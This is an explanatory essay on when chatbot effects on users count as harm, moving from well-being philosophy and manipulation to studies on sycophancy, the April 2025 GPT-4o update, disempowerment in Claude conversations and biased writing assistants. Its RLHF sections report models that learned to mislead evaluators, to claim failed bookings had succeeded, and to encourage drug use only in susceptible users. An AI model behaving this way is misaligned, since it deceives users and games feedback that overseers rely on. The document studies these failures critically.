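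A choice deserves less weight when the person doesn't know what the alternatives are like. Consider an orphan monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. When someone offers him work outside as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay without knowing what those lives are like. Tom knows what friendship is like, so his choice deserves more weight than the monk's. A thirteen-year-old who has grown up with a chatbot and never had a close friend is more like the monk. The informed version also has an awkward case, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, and they would have to say the same of Tom's evenings if he still preferred them when fully informed.

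Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. If friendship is on the list, Tom has lost something valuable even though he doesn't miss it. Critics find this view elitist. On a hybrid theory, friendship benefits a person only if he enjoys or wants it, so Tom would not benefit from going back to his friends unless he came to enjoy or want their company again.

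Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) makes the difference between these theories clearer. The imagined machine gives a person any experience he wants, such as writing a great novel, without his knowing that he is plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

Suppose another user, Ursula, has evenings just as pleasant as Tom's but falsely believes that the chatbot loves her. A hedonist would say the two are equally well off as long as she never finds out. On a desire theory, Ursula is worse off because she wants to be loved and isn't. The thought experiment bears less on Tom, who has no illusions about the software. Hedonists can reply that it is useful to value love and achievement for their own sake, since people who do so usually get more pleasure from life. According to the encyclopedia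 entry, this is their best defence, and hedonism should not be dismissed too quickly.

### When the preference itself has changed

Tom's gladness may itself be a result of the past year. Philosophers and economists have long worried about people who come to like whatever they have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference has adapted to his options through a process he neither controls nor notices, which Elster distinguishes from deliberately learning to like what one can get. Tom would resemble the fox if his friends had moved away and he had then decided that people are tiring, but his friends were still there and the chatbot only added an option.

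Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring welfare by how satisfied people say they are. He cited a 1944 health survey in Bengal, a year after a famine, in which widows reported far less ill health than widowers, although other evidence suggested that women were more deprived. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until they learned from a government programme that things could be different.

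Nussbaum instead proposes a list of central capabilities, things people should be able to do and be, including living with and for others. She asks whether people are able to do these things and leaves them free to choose not to. If Tom could still ring his friends and go back to playing with them, he has the capability and has chosen not to use it. But if a year of undemanding conversation has left him too nervous to ring them, he has lost something that asking how satisfied he is would not reveal.

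Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), defines a harmful adaptive preference more narrowly, as one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. She warns that outsiders often mistake a reasonable compromise for a harmful preference, and she wants those who suspect one to talk with the person concerned. If Tom has a severe stammer and finds football evenings humiliating, he may have weighed his options better than a researcher could.

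A product can also change what its users want. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they cannot fully imagine beforehand. Asking people in advance whether they would approve of such a change is therefore of limited use. Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) giving weight to the values a person held in the past, holds now and will hold later, but people still have to decide how much weight each deserves.

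*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the answer depends on whether the effect is judged by the user's earlier or later preferences. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the result, which would have horrified her at the start.

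They also work through the case of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob hates this at first and scores the first step at −100. Once he has changed he loves it, and he scores each later step at +100. Over H steps the total is

score = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

which comes to −100 for one step, 0 for two and +100 for three. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, a system that plans three or more steps ahead gets its best score by converting him. Nobody needs to have wanted conspiracy theorists, because the system only has to add up Bob's reactions as they occur.

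Judging everything by Bob's final values is worse, because it rewards converting him even over a single step. Judging by initial values protects him in this case but can keep other people in the values they started with. If a user starts out with unhealthy patterns of thought and endorses them, a therapy chatbot trained on those initial preferences would encourage the patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

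Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule accepts a system only if every version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system:

expected score with the system ≥ expected score without it, for every version of the person

If Tom would have disliked the idea, a year ago, of living as he does now, the chatbot probably fails this rule. But often the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems welcome. Bob could be a pupil who hates mathematics until a good teacher wins him over, and the numbers alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

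### Influence that bypasses judgement

How much weight Tom's present approval deserves may depend on how he came to hold it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily discover by examining his own decision. Suppose Tom's app detected that he wavered on Tuesday afternoons and sent its most affectionate messages then. Under this definition, if he could not have known this, the app's makers manipulated him, however glad he is now. They would not have manipulated him if the app had openly asked him to stay in.

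The definition does not depend on whether the outcome is good, so an app that secretly steered Tom to football would also be manipulating him. People who count autonomy as part of well-being can call that a harm. Others may say the app wronged him but left him better off.

Some manipulation is open, as Klenk points out in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one example, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, and he doesn't need to hide any of the pressure from her. Klenk therefore defines manipulation as careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls this the indifference view, because a manipulator chooses what will work without aiming to show the other person good reasons.

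The disagreement matters for sycophancy. Users can see a chatbot's flattery, and perhaps no engineer meant to deceive anyone, so the flattery may not count as hidden influence. It fits Klenk's account more easily if training selected replies for pleasing users rather than for showing them good reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* likewise excludes only accidental influence. But the broader definition also covers catchy advertising jingles and much ordinary charm, which few people would want researchers to count as harms.

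### The case for leaving Tom alone

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him to do anything. His reasons were that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than others do, that society usually interferes badly in private life, and that everyone learns from those who try unusual ways of living. On this view, Tom is the authority on his own life. He spent ten years with those friends, and the researchers have only a questionnaire to go on. Perhaps he found the friends dull and kept seeing them out of duty.

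History supports Mill. Eighteenth-century moralists warned that novels would ruin young readers, and American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. Experts have so often mistaken unfamiliar ways of living for harmful ones that they should hesitate to conclude that a contented adult has been harmed.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden argues that there is no good reason to believe people have true preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. Many behavioural economists assume that they do, and that full information, attention and self-control would reveal them. But a diner who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter may have no deeper preference for either. If he has none, a planner who "corrects" his choice is only replacing his preference with her own. Likewise, there may be no fact about what a perfectly informed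 Tom would want.

Mill limited his principle to people "of full age, and the ordinary amount of understanding" (quoted in *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, The Victorian Web), so it does not protect a chatbot's influence on children or on someone in an acute delusional episode. He also allowed a passer-by to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. A user who doesn't know that an app is ruining his sleep is in a similar position, but there is time to warn him.

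Feinberg's liberalism includes the maxim that nobody wrongs a person who consents, as *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* notes. Users can hardly consent to an effect they don't know about, so an anti-paternalist can't easily use the maxim to dismiss unnoticed effects. But this reply doesn't apply to Tom, who knows that he sees fewer people and is happy with that.

Anti-paternalists object to interference, and measuring an effect does not interfere with anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can hold a highly élitist theory of well-being and still oppose all paternalism. Researchers could find that an app isolates its users, publish the finding and leave Tom to do as he likes. Trying to get him to return to football would be harder to justify, especially if it involved deceit. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* discusses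 exaggerating the dangers of smoking to stop a woman from smoking, which overrides her own weighing of the risks.

Sugden's argument also implies that if Tom has no settled preference about his evenings, the app's design helps determine how he spends them, much as the counter's layout determines what the diner eats. Leaving the design alone then leaves that influence with a company that may earn more when he stays in.

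Mill's claim that people know their own feelings best is open to doubt too. Daniel Haybron, in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007), argues that people can be wrong even about how they feel now. He gives the example of a person who lives with a whining refrigerator and stops noticing the noise. When it stops, he realises that it was unpleasant and that he has a headache. Tom might likewise be tense or low without noticing, and sincerely say that he is content. Even a hedonist could then count his unnoticed feelings as a harm.

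Haybron's argument would be dangerous if experts could use it to overrule anyone who says they are happy. To show that Tom is wrong about himself, they would need separate evidence, such as how he rates his mood at random moments or how he feels after two weeks without the app.

### Four practical tests

Researchers have to judge whether an effect is a harm before philosophers agree on a theory of well-being, but they could apply four tests suggested by the dispute.

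Researchers can ask whether a user would object to an effect if he knew about it. They could describe the effect to randomly chosen users and record their responses. The answer may depend on when they ask, because a user might have objected a year ago but not today. Even on an informed-desire theory, the answer is only evidence of whether the effect is a harm, because getting something a person would want if informed does not benefit him unless he actually wants it.

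To judge whether an effect is a harm, researchers can ask the user later whether he regrets it. This takes little more than a follow-up survey, but it leaves the final judgment to someone the chatbot may have changed. It also misses users who never learn about the effect.

Researchers can ask whether the influence bypassed a user's judgement. The evidence comes mainly from the product's design and the conversations. Such influence overlaps with disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

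Finally, they can ask whether the effect set back an interest that Tom already had. This would require recording people's goals before they start using the product, because Tom may no longer remember how much he once cared about his friends.

The tests often give different results. In the table, Tom's app secretly timed its messages to keep him at home, even though he had wanted to stay close to his friends.

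| Case | Would object if informed | Regrets it later | Judgement bypassed | Existing interest set back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Not now | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man loses part of a pension through a chatbot's honest mistake about divorce law and never finds out | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An app secretly steers a willing user into taking more exercise | Perhaps | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot openly argues a student out of becoming a lawyer, and she is glad | No | No | No | Yes, judged by her old goal |

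None of these people regrets anything, so none is likely to complain. The pension case is the clearest harm, because the man has lost money he wanted and would object if he knew. The student's case is the weakest, because she considered the arguments and changed her mind, as people should be free to do. Steering someone into exercise may wrong him, but it doesn't make him less healthy.

Whether to count Tom as harmed depends on how far the hidden influence discredits his present approval. If an adult knowingly swaps football for a chatbot without such influence, there is a strong case for not counting him as harmed, unless companionship is a welfare interest like health. But Tom's approval is partly a product of the influence he is supposed to be judging, so what he wanted at the start deserves more weight. Researchers can leave this judgment to readers by reporting the result of each test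 separately, such as how many users became more isolated, how many of those had wanted to keep their friends, and how many objected when they learned what the app had done.

The test of existing interests works badly for children. A thirteen-year-old may never have formed the goal of having close friends, in which case an app cannot set that goal back. Researchers would have to rely on welfare interests, such as sleep, health and the ability to make friends, which she has even if she has never thought about them.

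## User ratings that reward harmful answers

Tom, the contented user of the previous section, would probably give his chatbot a thumbs-up. Companies collect these ratings because they cost almost nothing, and use them to decide whether a new version of a chatbot improves on the old one and often to train the next version. Both uses assume that people tend to approve of answers that do them good. That assumption is reasonable when the fault is code that crashes, but much less safe when the chatbot agrees with the user too readily. Evidence from experiments and deployed chatbots suggests that overly agreeable answers can get better ratings than sound ones.

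### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Models endorsed the action | Humans endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
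| General requests for advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | no comparison |

The paper's best-known figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford University (2026), where most of the team work, this figure combines the general requests and the Reddit posts. It appears to be the average of a 48-point gap and a 51-point gap, which would make it a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The relative increase on general requests was larger than 49%, as the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

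The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts on which other users had ruled against the writer. The gap would presumably be smaller on a random sample of posts. The percentages count only answers that clearly took a side. For general advice, the median model gave 885 such answers, so most of its answers neither endorsed nor rejected what the user had done.

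Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after registering their planned analysis. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit posts and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a live chatbot, which the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

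The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
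| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chats are the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Participants who received sycophantic answers in them still felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends, yet they rated the answers more highly and trusted the chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues also examined participants' letters to the other person in the dispute. Among people who had received sycophantic answers, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

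Participants' opinion of the adviser was a poor guide to its influence on them. In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed a person had written theirs. Those who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and someone already annoyed with that person can easily miss the omission.

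Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Every chatbot either validated or disapproved of the user's behaviour, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged the conflicts, and some participants were presumably correct to think they were in the right. Most of the outcomes are intentions that participants stated after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed some of their participants for three weeks and found that immediate emotional support from a sycophantic AI was followed by worse feelings about talking to people.

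### Do people like flattery or dislike disagreement?

Later work has questioned what people are approving of. Cheng's group had divided sycophancy into five behaviours, such as validating feelings and accepting the user's framing of a problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) criticised this framework because the five behaviours came from theory and nobody had tested whether people perceive them as distinct. Rehani and colleagues asked 877 people to rate conversations between a chatbot and a user, and found three components instead: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

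Readers thought well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of obsequious ones, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. So people don't like everything that researchers call sycophancy. But these readers were judging other people's conversations, and flattery may be easier to recognise when it is aimed at somebody else.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, which Cheng's experiments had not included. They compared it with three versions of the same model instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

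Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and also trusted the chatbot less. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference. The results suggest that users penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, at least when the ordinary chatbot is already quite agreeable.

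People may have rated the objective version lower because of its tone, since the instructions changed both its tone and its willingness to disagree. Tone is probably not the whole explanation, because when Cheng and colleagues varied it separately, a warmer style did not significantly change how people rated the quality of the answers. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy in a different task from the one people rated, so nobody in their study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

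For a company comparing two versions of a chatbot, it makes little practical difference whether users like flattery or dislike contradiction. Users would still give a lower score to the version that gave way less often to false claims. Participants also became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. The company might count this against the objective version even though it is one of that version's better effects, since some participants may have had good reason to be less sure.

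### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in political conversations, across three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, people briefly discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views or one told to question them, while a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

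Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a validating chatbot were also more likely to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. They preferred the validating chatbots and chose to use them. A short conversation with a chatbot instructed to agree is a poor reason to become more certain, though a more extreme opinion is not necessarily a worse one.

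In the third experiment, some versions of the sycophantic chatbot gave participants facts supporting their side, while others only validated their opinion. The one-sided facts were mainly what made opinions more extreme and certain, while people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation. If a company removed the validating language but kept the one-sided facts, its chatbot would seem less sycophantic but would still make people overconfident.

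Asking users to report bias would not help much either. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, so users would mostly report the chatbots that made them less sure of themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described the effects of relying on users' approval of its answers in an update to GPT-4o, released over 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

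The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added an extra training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

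Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company compares the two groups' thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These results were also good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

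OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them warned that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but models did not have to pass a test for sycophancy before release. Managers relied on favourable numbers despite the unease of a few colleagues, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

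OpenAI then monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback from users, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User feedback helped expose the problem within days, although the same kind of feedback had helped cause it. One likely reason is that the change was sudden, so people who had used ChatGPT on Wednesday could compare it with Friday's version. They could not have made that comparison if the same shift had been spread over a year of small updates, each slightly more popular than the last.

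In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block a release over testers' concerns, even when A/B tests looked good, and to test for sycophancy before future releases. The account is candid, but it comes from the company that made the mistake and gives no figures for the ratings.

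### What Claude users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, published the largest study of how ratings relate to harm in a deployed chatbot. Most of the data came from Anthropic, where the two first-named researchers worked, and concerned its chatbot Claude. The study asks whether a conversation leaves a person less able to see the world accurately and act on his own values, which it calls disempowerment. There are three kinds:

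- Reality distortion makes a user's beliefs less accurate, as when the chatbot confirms that his colleagues are spying on him.
- Value judgement distortion replaces a user's own sense of what matters. He may ask whether his partner is "toxic" and accept the answer as a verdict.
- Action distortion leads a user to act against his values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message that the chatbot wrote and that he would never have written himself.

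Losing a skill is disempowering in this sense only if the person needs it to see clearly or live by their values. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Deferring to an adviser is also not a problem in itself.

Researchers who see only a transcript usually can't tell what the user values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the risk of these effects, or disempowerment potential. They took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the risk in the rest from none to severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. For actions, it is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of their life.

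Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but among 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The risk was also higher when the user was in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute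 crisis.

These figures are rough. The grading model came within one step of human graders more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that was not severe. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as precise.

More than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 were graded the same way. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation, and this was true of all three kinds of harm.

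They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which they call actualised disempowerment. Approval ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or made a judgement that was not their own.

The difference fits the way people find out about each kind of harm. A user who sends his former girlfriend a message drafted by Claude may learn within an hour that she has blocked him. Some users who sent such messages wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". A user who now believes his family is conspiring against him gets no such correction, especially if every later event seems to confirm it. Users with beliefs like this wrote "you've opened my eyes", and most still held them when the conversation ended. Some had already ended relationships or lost money because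 of them.

But part of the contrast comes from the method. The grading model identified regretted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who express regret to a chatbot are unlikely to press thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a compliment. Each group's ratings would therefore have tended in the direction found even if ratings had no deeper connection with harm. The finding about potential is more informative because the grading there depends on how the user and Claude behaved and requires neither thanks nor regret.

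That finding has limits too, because the few users who rate anything may differ from the rest. Someone who finds Claude's flattery off-putting may close the window without rating it, leaving the ratings to people who enjoyed it. Differences between topics could also mislead. If programmers mostly press thumbs-down when their code fails, while people discussing a break-up mostly press thumbs-up out of gratitude, personal conversations will score higher whatever Claude says. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each topic, which makes that explanation less likely.

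The researchers also had only one rating per conversation, so a user might have been rewarding the twenty helpful answers around a harmful one. More importantly, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer at the same point, and he might have liked it even more. The ratings show that disempowerment potential did not put users off, but not that they preferred it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are a useful complement because they assigned the answers at random.

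In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. This may reflect a change in Claude or its users, but it could also reflect a change in which conversations get rated. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people complain about them less, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. A company that tracked harm only in rated conversations could therefore see an increase even if the only change was in who gave ratings.

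### From ratings to training

Misleading ratings do more damage when a company trains a chatbot on them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, and the company trains a preference model to predict their choices. The preference model then scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The preference model can only learn what the raters noticed. If they liked answers because the answers agreed with them, it will score agreeable answers higher.

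Preference models commonly turn choices into scores with this formula, where r is the score of an answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^0.41, which is 1.5. If 20% of the chatbot's answers flatter at the start, the odds are 0.25. After five rounds the odds are about 1.9, so 65% of answers flatter. After ten rounds 94% do, even though people still prefer the candid answer in 40% of comparisons. Real training has counterweights, such as other rewards for accuracy and safety, and the GPT-4o update went wrong when OpenAI weakened them.

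Two studies from 2024 showed the danger with the smaller models of the time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary training methods and did not try to make the models deceptive. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

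After training, the evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task and the reward, but the work was hardly more correct. In one question-answering test, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers as right, up from 41% before training. The trained model became better at defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that passed simple tests but was harder to read, and it made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

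The time limits made the evaluators' job harder, and for programming, training rewarded passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human judgement. However, the evaluators knew that answers might be wrong and earned more for judging them correctly, so they had more reason to check than most people who use a chatbot.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. After the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning the weather in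 New York. Users who decide not to travel have even less reason to complain than users who discover that they have no ticket.

In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Most simulated users approved of sound advice, but a few approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

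Some invented numbers show why training leads there. Suppose that 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice, but only 20% of susceptible users do, and that 90% of susceptible users approve of encouragement. If everyone gets sound advice, overall approval is

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8%

If the chatbot encourages only the susceptible users, it is

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%

An A/B test would record an improvement of 1.4 points. Ordinary users would notice no change, and susceptible users would be pleased. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. The models trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training, because nothing in the tests triggered the behaviour.

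Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Their study therefore shows what training can do if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do. They argue that the proportion matters less than one might expect, because the model learned to behave badly even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it.

Companies now train on much more than user ratings, including written principles for how the model should behave, and the result depends on the mixture. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used another model to label the disempowering answers. They then had the preference model pick the best answer from increasingly large groups.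 Disempowering answers should have won more often as the groups grew if the preference model tended to score them higher than other answers, and less often if it scored them lower.

Neither happened to any substantial degree. The preference model did not show the preference that users who rated Claude appeared to have, which suggests that other training goals can offset the influence of user approval. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. However, the test used artificial prompts, and similar answers sometimes received different labels, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

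If a chatbot already gives disempowering answers to some of these prompts, selecting the answers that a neutral preference model scores highest will leave the rate roughly unchanged. To lower it, a company would need a training signal that reflects how people fared afterwards, such as ratings collected from the same users weeks later, when they have had time to see the results.

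## Experiments on persuasion and errors that people do not detect

People who rate a chatbot's answer may not know that it changed their opinion, or that a company paid for it to do so. Experiments on AI persuasion can measure whether people's opinions or choices changed, whether they noticed an attempt to influence them, and whether they thought the attempt had worked. These results often differ. For example, a shopper may recognize a sales pitch and feel sure that it had no effect, but still buy a more expensive kettle because of it.

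### Writing assistants with opinions

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

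Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side. In a survey after the task, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistant that opposed social media moved opinion about as far the other way, and each shift was about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help. People who finished quickly leaned furthest towards the assistant's view in their posts, but those who spent four to six minutes on the task also leaned that way, so haste explains only part of the effect.

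Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, but more than half called the suggestions balanced.

About 20% of the people who disagreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it. So the people whose minds it had most room to change were less likely to report a change. Both figures may overstate how many people were aware of being influenced, since someone could say yes simply because the assistant had supplied a good phrase.

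*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people and newer models. In the first, on standardised tests in schools, attitudes moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). A plain list of the same arguments had less effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

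In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person's opinion shifted without relying on memory. The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not change. Roughly three-quarters of those who had used an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them.

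The researchers expected warnings to help, because warnings have had some success against misinformation. They told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. Such a warning doesn't show a writer which of her sentences she would have written without the suggestions. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion. Her co-author Mor Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

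These assistants were probably more one-sided than most commercial ones. Jakesch and colleagues had people check a sample of complete sentences that their model had suggested, and 86% of the sentences supported the side the model had been instructed to support. The experiments show how a biased assistant can affect an unsuspecting writer, but they did not measure how biased the assistants in ordinary email programs are.

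### Assistants with hidden aims

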